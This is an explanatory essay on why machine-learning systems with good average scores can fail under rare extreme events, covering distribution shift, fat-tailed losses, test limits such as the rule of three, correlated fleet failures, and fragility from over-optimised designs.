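# How deployed AI systems cope with rare extreme events and changing conditions

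## The problem: good average scores and rare extreme events

A deployed AI system is a trained model that people use to make, or help make, real decisions, such as pricing a flight, flagging a card payment as fraud, grading an eye scan or steering a taxi. Engineers build most of these systems by machine learning rather than by writing rules by hand. They collect past cases, each with an input (the scan) and a known answer (diseased or healthy), and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the known ones. Then they test the model on past cases they held back from training, and release it if its score is good enough.

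Training measures how close the model's answers are with a loss, a penalty for each wrong or inexact answer. It searches for the settings θ that minimize the average penalty over n past cases, (1/n) Σ L(caseᵢ, θ). The final score is usually an average too, such as the share of scans that the model grades correctly. A *measured target* is any score, loss or reward that engineers train or select a system to improve. It stands in for what the users want, which may be rather different, such as never missing a disease that causes blindness.

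*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the test on held-out data as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data of the same sort. The model can still fail badly on individual cases while its aggregate performance holds, and the contract no longer applies once the future data are of a different sort.

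### When new cases differ from old ones

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is right, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an answer is right given the input. Researchers classify shifts by which of these changes, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual definitions.

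In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the answer does not. The survey's example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night. The brightness and contrast are new, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian.

In a *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose fever with a cough occurs in 80% of patients who have flu and in 10% of those who don't. In a quiet month, 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, and a patient with both symptoms has about a 30% chance of having it. In an epidemic month, 30% of patients have flu, and that chance rises to 77%. A model fitted to the quiet month will still estimate 30% during the epidemic, so it will understate the risk for every patient with both symptoms.

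In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and right answers changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, a model might value used cars by make, age and mileage. After the city announces a ban on diesel engines, a diesel car of the same make, age and mileage is worth much less.

Much of the mathematics of shift assumes that only one kind of shift happens at a time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but that critics find them insufficient for common tasks. The paper studies a kind of shift in which both occur, one after the other. Real events can also cause several changes at once. A recession changes who applies for a loan, how many borrowers default and which kinds of borrowers default, perhaps all within a quarter.

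### Drift and shock

The pace of a shift matters as much as its kind. In slow drift, such as used-car prices falling by half a percent a month, valuation errors stay small and engineers can retrain on new sales before much harm is done. A *shock* is a sudden, large change in conditions that affects many decisions at once. On the morning after the diesel announcement, every valuation of a diesel car is too high, and it will take weeks of sales to show by how much. A dealer with a few hundred cars hardly notices the errors on an ordinary day, because some valuations are too high and others too low, but in a shock the errors are all in the same direction and no longer cancel out.

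Some shocks are of a kind that somebody wrote down in advance. A port authority knows about storm surges even if it has never had a bad one, and can test its systems against a simulated surge. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a study of the part of a mobile network that links phones by radio, call such events anticipated: past events or a reasoned analysis of threats can predict them. Unanticipated events are those that no designer can predict with any specificity. Among their possible sources the study lists oversights in the design itself, natural disasters, political instability, deliberate attacks and phenomena unknown to science. (An unanticipated event that keeps happening soon stops being unanticipated, so the hard cases are all rare.)

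Matthiesen and colleagues conclude from this that a strategy based mainly on a list of damaging events is unlikely to succeed, and that generating artificial training data for unlisted events is futile. That seems too strong. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, define a "black swan" as a catastrophe to which the system's own model of the world assigns almost no probability, or whose harm it underestimates. They add that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them, so the list can grow. An unlisted cause may also have a listed effect. A network that copes with losing a mast to a flood will probably cope with losing it to something nobody thought of. But there is no way to test beforehand for a shock whose effects are also new.

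### Two systems with the same average

A hypothetical power company uses software to decide how many repair crews to keep on call. System A keeps many and costs the company 10 units every day, with or without a storm. System B keeps fewer and costs 9 units on an ordinary day, but 1,009 on the one day in a thousand when a severe storm brings down the lines.

| | Ordinary day | Storm day | Long-run average | Average in a year without a storm |
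|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System B | 9 | 1,009 | 0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × 1,009 = 10 | 9 |

The long-run averages are equal, but the worst days differ by a factor of a hundred. The company has only a log of past days, not the long-run average. If storm days occur independently, the chance that a year passes without one is 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. For three years it is 33%. The company would have to run B for about 3,000 days, over eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one storm day. Real storms cluster, which makes the quiet stretches longer.

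System B has a *hidden failure mode*, a way of failing that ordinary tests and daily operation do not reveal. After a year of daily operation, a manager who compares the two logs will most likely find B 10% cheaper and choose it. But B saves that money by not paying for crews, and the storm is so expensive because those crews are missing.

A score that only counts errors can hide even more, because it ignores how large each error is. The forum post *the benchmark trap* argues that a benchmark (a standard public test) weights losses equally across its test cases, while real payoffs tend to be concentrated and lopsided. Two fraud filters with 99% accuracy get the same score even if one misses only small thefts and the other misses a theft that empties a pension account.

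D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting values. On ordinary test pictures, all 50 were right about 75.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's ordinary score was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated ones. In a second experiment, closer to practical use, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their last training stage. Their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the ten gave similarly reliable probabilities on every familiar type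 of camera but differed in reliability on the new one.

Pixelation cut average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%. Most of that damage was common to all 50 models, and the differences between them were small by comparison, so testing any one of them on pixelated pictures would have revealed the main problem. The experiment still shows that models with equal scores are not interchangeable, and later work supports this. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property, whether one can prove that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. Across 10 seeds, that measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, against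 0.1% for plain accuracy in an older study of 50 seeds. The two studies used different models and data, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

### The claim and the opposing view

The claim at issue is that optimising a measured target hides or increases *tail risk*, the part of expected harm that comes from rare extreme events. These are two separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that excellent average performance can hide rare, severe failures, and that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that an event's contribution to the average training loss shrinks to zero in proportion to its probability. An event with a loss of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million adds only 0.001 to the average, so a tiny improvement on ordinary days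 lowers the average more than any preparation for the event. Engineers can give rare cases extra weight, but only if those cases are in the training data.

The proof assumes that the loss from an event stays fixed as its probability shrinks. If an event becomes ten times rarer but also ten times worse, it adds as much to the average as before. Whether rarer events are that much worse in a given field depends on the shape of the tail of the harm distribution.

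The claim that optimisation *increases* tail risk is stronger than the claim that it gives systems no incentive to prepare for storms. It requires a trade-off, as in System B, which keeps costs low on ordinary days by giving up storm cover. Jin and Lee make a similar claim. They argue that over-optimisation for narrow tasks produces brittle abilities that fail badly outside those tasks, and that fixed tests give developers a false sense of security. However, theirs is a position paper that relies more on argument than on measurement.

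The opposing view draws on the success of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP held up better under distribution shift than any earlier model. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most models trained on ImageNet lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on a freshly collected version of the same test, while CLIP models lose 6. Models that score higher on the ordinary test also score higher on shifted ones, so the researchers fitted a curve that predicts an older model's shifted score from its ordinary score, and measured a new model's robustness by how far it scored above that curve. They then tested five possible causes one by one. Training with captions instead of plain labels on the same 463,622 images added no robustness. The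 variety of the training images explained nearly all of the gain.

D'Amour's own figures point the same way. A larger model with pre-training on some 300 million images got 55.5% of the pixelated pictures right, where the smaller models managed 19.7%. (Its copies still differed from each other far more on some corrupted pictures than on clean ones.)

That result may reflect robustness, or the training data may simply have included similar pictures, since the web is full of blurred and badly compressed photographs. Mayilvahanan (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) trained CLIP models on data that kept natural photographs apart from drawings and other renditions, found that familiar kinds of example explained much of the performance, and concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025, *LAION-C*)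 addressed this problem with six distortions so artificial that they should hardly exist online, such as pictures rebuilt from tiles of other pictures. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions, though people did better on the strongest version of one that redraws the image in bent vertical lines.

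This is the best evidence for the opposing view, but one large model in the same study scored 99.8% on ordinary pictures and only 24.6% on pictures covered with stray image patches. Training it on the distortions raised its accuracy to 67.4% on the patches, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. Other tests found broader weaknesses in large models. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that they do well on controlled data sets but often less well on real-world ones. *OODBench* (2026) finds that every vision-language model it tested scored significantly lower on *out-of-distribution* pictures, those unlike the training data, than on familiar ones.

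It makes no difference to a driver in fog whether the car's software generalises or was trained on a lot of fog data. The opposing view is right that varied data improve real systems in conditions someone has recorded, but it is much less useful for events missing from every record. These experiments also don't weight errors by the harm they do, so mislabelling a cat counts the same as mislabelling a truck.

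### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical arguments are exact, but their assumptions differ from the conditions of actual systems. Jin and Lee, for instance, cite a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one *can construct* a mistaken picture of the world under which the best-looking plan is catastrophic. They infer that such catastrophes are inevitable in complex systems. The theorem alone does not support this inference, because it does not show how often real systems have such a mistaken picture.

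Controlled experiments like the one by Fang and colleagues can isolate a cause, but they cover only the extreme conditions that the experimenter has thought to list. Navaie points out that the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can give full assurance. Statistical forecasts of untested failures also depend on what was tested. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), leaving a rare kind of input out of the test set biases the forecast towards underestimating risk.

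Measurements of deployed systems come from real conditions but include few extreme events. A pandemic may affect a hundred million automated decisions and still count as only one event. Operators also tend to intervene partway through, so the records from then on reflect the combined performance of the system and the operators. Case reports prove that a failure was possible and show how it unfolded, but they cannot establish how often such failures happen, because nobody writes up the extreme events in which nothing went wrong and the company involved often holds the logs.

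Trials of protective methods share the limits of other experiments, and independent checks may be scarce. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment (the work of keeping AI systems' behaviour acceptable to people) and found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. With only ten papers and one reader, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Management practices are harder to judge, because success means that a disaster did not happen. By the same arithmetic as in the power company example, a firm that has followed a rule for three years without a catastrophe has learned rather little about whether the rule works.

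## What fat tails do to test results

How strongly a record without large losses supports a system's safety depends on how large losses can get. Suppose X is the loss from one decision, in money, injuries or any other unit, and P(X > x) is the probability that this loss exceeds x. The tail of X is how this probability falls as x grows.

A quantity is *light-tailed* if the probability falls at least exponentially fast, so that P(X > x) ≤ C·e^(−λx) for some positive constants C and λ. Human height is an example. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if no such bound holds, however small λ is. It is *fat-tailed* if the probability falls as a power of size:

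P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. L(x) is a factor that varies slowly when x is large (formally, L(kx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every k > 0). In the simplest case L(x) is constant, so doubling x always divides the probability by 2^α. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an example with α = 2, in which one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million.

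Every fat-tailed quantity is heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed ones are not fat-tailed. The usual example is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows the bell-shaped normal curve. (Terms differ between authors. Taleb calls the wider class "thick-tailed" and avoids the word "heavy".)

Fat tails also change how large totals come about. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, most likely one of them has nearly all of it. An insurer can pool losses that are distributed like heights, because it would take many bad cases in the same year to ruin it, but one case is enough if losses are distributed like wealth.

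### A worked example

Suppose losses follow an exact power law with α = 1.2 and a smallest loss of 1, so P(X > x) = x^(−1.2). The mean is α/(α − 1) = 1.2/0.2 = 6. A loss exceeds 6 with probability 6^(−1.2), or 12%, so 88% of losses lie below the mean. The worst fraction q of losses accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected total, which is q^(1/6) here. The table compares this power law with an exponential distribution that has the same mean but a light tail.

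| | Exponential, mean 6 | Power law, α = 1.2, mean 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses below the mean | 63% | 88% |
| Loss exceeded once in 1,000 cases | 41 | 316 |
| Loss exceeded once in a million cases | 83 | 100,000 |
| Share of expected loss from the worst 1% | 6% | 46% |
| Share of expected loss from the worst 0.1% | 0.8% | 32% |

Suppose engineers run 1,000 independent tests. The chance that none of them is a one-in-1,000 case or worse is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If that happens, the engineers will see an average loss of about 4.1 instead of the true 6, and they will see no sign in the data that a third of the expected loss is missing. Under the exponential distribution, a sample without these cases would miss less than 1% of the expected loss.

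More tests make the estimate more precise, but slowly. Taleb calculates how many observations it takes to estimate a mean as precisely as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. For a family of one-sided fat-tailed distributions, he gets 737 observations at an exponent of 1.5, about 1.9 million at 1.25 and about 186 trillion at 1.125. The exponent in the example is 1.2, between 1.25 and 1.125.

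Treating a threshold as if it were the typical loss beyond it can also badly understate risk. The average loss beyond a threshold K is K·α/(α − 1), which is 6K here. Losses above 316 occur once in 1,000 cases, so they contribute 0.001 × 6 × 316, or about 1.9 per case. An engineer who used the threshold itself would get 0.001 × 316, or about 0.3. Taleb sums this up by saying that fat-tailed quantities have no typical large deviation. In the exponential case, by contrast, the average loss beyond 41 is only 47.

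An accuracy score doesn't show the effects of fat tails. It is an average of ones and zeros, which have no fat tail, so it settles quickly however much harm the errors do. Taleb makes the same point about forecasters' scores and adds that a forecaster can be right 99.99% of the time and still go bankrupt.

### The rule of three

If a system passes n independent tests without a single failure, its failure rate p may still be above zero. The probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests it is 0.3%. (The rule also works backwards. It is the reason the power company had to wait about 3,000 days to be 95% sure of seeing a one-in-1,000 storm.)

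The bound is the same for thin-tailed quantities, such as height, and fat-tailed ones, such as wealth. Taleb derives a more general result. After n independent draws from any continuous distribution, the probability Z that the next draw will exceed the largest so far has approximately the density n·e^(−nz), so the chance that Z is above 3/n is e^(−3), or about 5%.

How much the unseen cases add to the expected loss depends on the tail of the loss distribution. If the tests miss the worst 0.3% of losses, they leave out 2% of the expected loss under the exponential distribution, 38% under the power law with α = 1.2, and 76% with α = 1.05. A thousand tests with no failures put the same upper limit on the failure rate in all three cases, but they don't limit how large the losses can be.

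The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand test drives in one dry week share the same weather, so they are closer to a single test of that weather than to a thousand independent tests. After a distribution shift, the bound applies only to the old conditions.

### How copies create tails

A company can also create a fat tail by running many copies of a system whose individual failures are small. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots run the same software, and each has a 1% chance of needing a human helper in any given hour, independently of the others. On average, 10 robots need help each hour, with a standard deviation of about 3. More than 30 need help in the same hour about once every 16 million hours, or 1,800 years.

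One can check this without a computer by using the Chernoff bound, an upper limit on the chance that a sum of independent yes-or-no events far exceeds its mean μ:

P(S ≥ (1 + δ)μ) ≤ (e^δ / (1 + δ)^(1 + δ))^μ

With μ = 10 and δ = 2.1, the bound on the probability of 31 or more requests is below one in a million, so thirty helpers seem to be more than enough.

In a second fleet, requests for help can also have a common cause. In one hour out of 1,000, the mobile network goes down and every robot stops. In all other hours, each robot needs help with a probability of 0.9%, so its overall rate is still 1% and the fleet's average is still 10 requests an hour. No test of a single robot, however long, can distinguish this fleet from the first one. But more than 30 requests now come about once every six weeks, and when that happens all 1,000 robots need help at once, far more than 30 helpers can handle.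 The number of requests can't exceed 1,000, so this is not strictly a power law.

This is a *correlated failure*, in which many copies fail together from a common cause. Failures can also spread from one case to the next. Taleb recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some epidemiologists compared the risk of dying from it with the risk of drowning in a swimming pool. The two risks may have been similar for one person at that moment. But an infection, unlike a drowning, raises the risk to neighbours, so swimming pools are an unlikely cause of a thousand sudden deaths.

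A fault that spreads can produce a true power law. Suppose it passes between connected systems and the number affected grows exponentially to X = e^R, where R is the growth rate multiplied by the time until someone stops it. If R is light-tailed, with P(R > r) = e^(−αr), then P(X > x) = P(R > ln x) = x^(−α). When X is large, a small error in the estimate of R becomes a large error in X. This model fits a computer worm better than robots that share a flaw but don't pass it on, and even a worm's spread is limited by the number of machines it can infect.

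### The fourth quadrant

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay written for the website Edge during the banking crisis, Taleb (2008) sorts decisions by what matters to the person deciding and by the kind of randomness involved.

| | Light tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Only whether it happens matters** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: difficulties are known, but few real decisions belong here |
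| **Its size matters too** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: decisions should not rest on statistical claims |

His argument for the last cell starts from the fact that people observe events, never the distribution that produced them. Many distributions fit the same record, and they differ most in the probabilities they give to events larger than any in it. Estimating the frequency of a rarer event takes a longer record, about 3,000 days for an event that happens once in 1,000 days and 15,000 for one that happens once in 5,000. If the rarest events are also the most harmful, people know least about the events that cause most of the harm. His technical paper on the same scheme, *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), goes further and calls the role of tail events impossible to compute.

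The essay's main evidence is financial. For one portfolio of derivatives tied to British interest rates, a single day accounted for close to 99% of the variation between 1988 and 2008. Taleb also computed tail exponents from more than 40,000 samples of economic data and found a typical error above 1. Even a smaller error could multiply the expected shortfall (the average loss beyond a chosen threshold) by more than ten.

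The book adds that one huge event can rule out a light tail, but no run of quiet days can prove one. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the mean. The chance of that is about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution. Taleb puts it at 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed distribution with an exponent of 2. By Bayes' rule, someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution before the loss should have given that distribution a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵ afterwards. This calculation allows only those two explanations. A third, such as a change in the market itself, would take some of the probability, but the normal distribution would still be extremely unlikely.

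The fourth quadrant is less useful for deciding which AI systems belong in it. Taleb treats every quantity whose distribution he doesn't know as fat-tailed, as a precaution. That may be a sensible rule for decisions, but it isn't evidence that a particular system's losses have a fat tail. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) say that expected performance is a weak guide for AI agents that route vehicles or balance power grids, because rare conditions can account for most of the losses to society. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate any tail from operating data.

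### Limits and extrapolation

Many losses have a ceiling. A thief can't take more from an account than it holds, and a vending machine can't lose more than its contents. Capping every loss in the power-law example at 100 lowers the mean from 6 to 4.0, and 1,000 tests are then enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 7%.

However, a ceiling helps only if it is low. With a ceiling of one million, the standard error from 1,000 tests is more than twice the mean, which is hardly better than having no ceiling. Similarly, the world's population is a ceiling on deaths in a pandemic, but it is too high to be useful for planning.

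Taleb would accept most of this, and ceilings on losses narrow his argument without refuting it. In the fourth quadrant, he advises people to avoid optimising, keep spare capacity and, where possible, "clip" the tail so that the decision moves into the third quadrant. For example, a payment filter that sends every transfer above $10,000 to a person limits what the software alone can lose on any one transfer, but not the total loss if one flaw lets through 50,000 smaller ones.

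*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of largest values, is a better reason to think that the fourth quadrant is not hopeless. One of its central theorems concerns the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u. For a very wide range of distributions, these excesses come to follow one formula as u rises:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a fat tail with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exponential, and a negative ξ means losses have an upper limit. An analyst picks a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the losses above it, and uses the formula to estimate the probability of losses larger than any on record. Some researchers do the same with a model's risk scores.

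Taleb recommends the method for pandemic policy. He and Pasquale Cirillo used a related approach for war casualties, first estimating the tail exponent and then calculating the mean from it. In their rescaled figures, recorded conflicts above the lowest threshold averaged 9.1 million casualties, while the mean calculated from the fitted tail was 31 million. Across the thresholds they tried, the fitted mean was 3.3 to 3.8 times the recorded one.

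For an exact power law with a known smallest value m, the best estimate of the exponent α from n losses xᵢ is n/Σ ln(xᵢ/m), with a standard error of about α/√n. In the worked example, 1,000 losses would give a 95% confidence interval for α of 1.13 to 1.27, which corresponds to a mean between about 4.6 and 9. With 100 losses, values of α within one standard error of the estimate give means from 4 to 13.5, and the 95% interval extends below 1, where the mean is infinite.

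The book calls the good behaviour of this estimate a "happy result", while the essay reports errors above 1. The results differ because the book's simulation draws independent values from an exact power law, whereas the essay uses real economic series, where nobody knows the size at which the power law begins, if it begins at all. An engineer with a log of AI failures faces the same uncertainty, usually with far less data.

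The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular threshold either. Even for the normal distribution, the largest values approach their limiting form "with extreme slowness", according to an early paper by the statisticians Fisher and Tippett that Taleb quotes. The fitted tail is also valid only for the conditions that produced the data. For example, a flood record from before a dam was built may be irrelevant afterward, even if it is long and clean.

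### Checking data for fat tails

The *maximum-to-sum check* is a simple way to look for a fat tail. The analyst divides the largest loss by the total of all losses so far, and plots the ratio as data accumulate. If losses are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite mean, the ratio must eventually shrink to zero. Using squared losses instead tests whether the variance is finite, and higher powers test for milder fat tails.

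Taleb calculated how much the largest daily change contributed to the sum of the fourth powers of daily changes in financial prices. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, one day in 56 years made up 79% of the total. For silver, the figure was 94% over 46 years. If the changes were normally distributed, the largest should contribute about 0.8%. These results don't show that the mean or variance is infinite. If the average fourth power never settles as data accumulate, the tail exponent is 4 or less, and the mean and variance are both still finite at an exponent of 3.

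The check is falsely reassuring when the big event hasn't happened yet, because the ratio then falls smoothly towards zero. It can also raise a false alarm, because one typing error in a log looks just like a catastrophe. Even when the ratio is heading for zero, it can take a long time to get close. In the worked example, the largest loss is typically around 9% of the total after 1,000 cases and still more than 2% after a million, so on a plot the ratio would be hard to tell from one that isn't heading for zero.

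The *Hill estimator* puts a number on the tail. One sorts the losses from largest to smallest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, chooses how many of the largest to use, k, and computes

α̂ = k / Σ ln(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁), summing over i = 1 to k.

This formula is the same as the one for an exact power law, except that the next-largest loss replaces the known minimum. Its standard error is about α/√k, where k counts only the extreme cases. It takes about 140 extreme cases to distinguish an exponent of 1.2, which gives a finite mean, from an exponent of 1, which gives an infinite one. If the power law holds only for the worst 5% of losses, getting that many requires around 2,800 losses in total.

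Choosing k is difficult because a small k leaves too few data and a large one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the power law. Worse, the estimator returns an exponent even when the losses don't follow a power law. On a large sample from the exponential distribution in the table, which has no fat tail, it gives about 3.8 from the worst 5% of losses and about 5.5 from the worst 1%. This drift is a warning sign, because with a real power law the estimate levels off further into the tail. Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a flat stretch. In a small sample, noise can hide the drift or produce a flat stretch.

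Both methods treat the losses as independent, but extreme losses often aren't. When Taleb shuffled the daily changes of the S&P 500 into random order, a measure of extremes settled as he lengthened the time window, which it hadn't done in the original series. He concluded that the fat tail came from turbulent days clustering together. For an AI system, the clusters may be even larger. If one storm causes 140 failures across a fleet, the log contains enough extreme cases for the Hill estimator, but they are evidence about only one storm.

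## Why systems tuned for normal conditions can be fragile

The size of a loss depends on both the shock and the system it hits. The same storm costs the power company 10 units with System A and 1,009 with System B.

A system is *fragile* if the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock, so that more variability means more harm on average. A porcelain cup can survive a thousand falls of a millimetre but not one fall of a metre. Taleb and Douady (2012) argue in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* that anything that has lasted and can still break must be fragile in this sense. Small shocks are so much more common than large ones that, if harm were proportional to size, the small ones would have destroyed it long ago.

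Strictly speaking, Taleb and Douady treat accelerating harm as the source of fragility, and define fragility itself by its effect on the tail. Let x be an outcome with density f(x), where low values are bad, Ω is the centre and K is a breaking point far below it. The tail loss is

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, taken over all x below K.

The same integral over all x below Ω gives s, a measure of ordinary downward variation. Fragility at K is ∂ξ/∂s, which is how fast the loss beyond the breaking point grows as ordinary variation increases.

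### Jensen's inequality and a simple test

Let h(x) be the harm from a shock of size x, and let m be the average size. If harm accelerates, the curve of h bends upward and lies on or above its tangent at m:

h(x) ≥ h(m) + h′(m)(x − m)

If we average both sides over all shocks, the last term disappears because the average of x − m is zero. The average of h(x) is therefore at least h(m), which is *Jensen's inequality*. For small variations, the difference is about half the curvature h″(m) times the variance of x, so average harm rises with variability even if the average shock stays the same. If harm is proportional to shock size, the curve is a straight line and variability does not affect average harm.

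One test for fragility needs no probabilities. It compares the harm at a normal value x with the average harm at x − d and x + d, where d is a chosen step. If the average is larger, harm accelerates over that range. In an example by Taleb and Douady, a government expects 9% unemployment and forecasts a budget deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The average of the two is 312.5 billion, so a forecast that ignores variation in unemployment is 112.5 billion too low. For an airport, they suggest raising and lowering traffic by 10% and comparing the expected travel times. If the increase adds much more travel time than the decrease saves, they call the system overoptimised.

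They also claim that the test outperforms bank stress tests and the usual financial measures of tail loss. They mention that the bank Dexia got into distress days after passing a stress test, but they report no trial comparing the methods.

### A help desk near its limit

Suppose a help desk can handle 100 requests an hour and takes them in order. In the standard single-server queue, requests arrive independently at random, and handling times follow an exponential distribution. If λ requests arrive per hour, a request takes an average of 1/(100 − λ) hours from arrival to completion.

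| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|
| 75 | 2.4 minutes |
| 80 | 3 minutes |
| 85 | 4 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes |
| 100 or more | grows without limit |

At 85 arrivals an hour, the mean time a request takes is 4 minutes. Ten fewer arrivals an hour shorten it by 1.6 minutes, but ten more lengthen it by 8. If the rate alternates between 75 and 95, spending equal time at each, it still averages 85, but the mean time averages 7.2 minutes. (The average over all requests is higher, 7.8 minutes, because more requests arrive in the busy periods.) These figures hold only if each rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which takes many hours at 95. If the rate changed every minute, the mean time would stay close to 4 minutes.

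The result of the test depends heavily on the size of the step. With a step of 1, the average is 4.02 minutes and the desk looks robust. The average rises to 4.5 minutes with a step of 5 and 7.2 with a step of 10, and with a step of 15 there is no finite average. Taleb and Douady therefore advise repeating the test with larger and larger steps, but someone still has to decide how large a step to try.

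When requests exceed the limit, the harm also continues after the surge ends. If 110 requests an hour arrive for eight hours, the backlog grows by about 80. When arrivals return to 85 an hour, the desk clears only 15 more requests an hour than it receives, so it needs over five hours to catch up. Remote staff who help stranded robotaxis can face the same kind of backlog, as they did in a blackout described later.

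Suppose a manager has a target of 15 minutes per request. At a steady 85 arrivals, cutting capacity from 100 to 90 saves a tenth of the cost and still meets the target, with a mean time of 12 minutes. But if arrivals rise to 95, the new desk's queue grows without limit, whereas the old desk would still have met the target with a mean time of 12 minutes.

### Highly optimized tolerance

The manager made the desk fragile by removing spare capacity. A design can also become fragile because all its protection is where its designers expect trouble. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, study this with a toy forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each square is empty or holds a tree. One spark lands, most likely near the upper left corner. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold trees afterwards.

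When trees are planted at random, the yield rises until the forest reaches a critical density. Above that density, most trees belong to one connected cluster, and the yield falls towards zero. In the designed version, an algorithm adds one tree at a time, always on the square that gives the highest expected yield. This leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks, and the yield exceeds 0.9. The firebreaks are close together where sparks are common but far apart where sparks are rare, so a spark in one of those low-risk areas burns a large block of trees.

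The tail of the fire sizes follows a power law, even though the chance of a spark falls off as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. Optimisation has therefore turned a light-tailed hazard into fat-tailed losses, at least up to the size of the grid. According to the review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the exact distribution depends on what the designer optimises and under which constraints, and it can be heavy-tailed without being a power law.

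Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimized tolerance*. The design copes very well with the disturbances it was made for, but it is extremely sensitive to flaws and to unexpected disturbances. One tree in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next block. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. In a randomly planted forest, neither change would affect the distribution of fires.

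Fires in the designed forest are much smaller on average than fires in a randomly planted forest of the same density. A fairer comparison is with a design less closely tuned to one pattern of sparks. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives Carlson and Doyle's rule for dividing a fixed amount of protection. If a place has spark probability p and protection S, and a spark there causes a loss of S^(−γ), the best division makes S proportional to p^(1/(γ+1)). At that point, moving a little protection from one place to another no longer lowers the expected loss.

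Take γ = 1 and two regions, a busy one with 99% of the sparks and a quiet one with 1%.

| | Tuned design | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Protection in busy / quiet region | 91% / 9% | 50% / 50% |
| Loss from a spark in the busy region | 1.1 | 2 |
| Loss from a spark in the quiet region | 11 | 2 |
| Expected loss, sparks as expected | 1.2 | 2 |
| Expected loss, sparks equally common in both | 6.0 | 2 |

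The tuned design has a 40% lower expected loss under the expected conditions, but its loss is three times as high after the shift. Even so, the share it gives to the quiet region is about nine times that region's share of the sparks. Optimisation can prepare quite generously for rare events, as long as the target includes them.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest model isn't meant to represent any specific system. They suggest that power grids and computer networks have the same combination of strengths and weaknesses, and that engineers can gain robustness by accepting less than the peak yield. But no one can tell from the model how often trained AI systems have this structure.

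### The expected-loss argument

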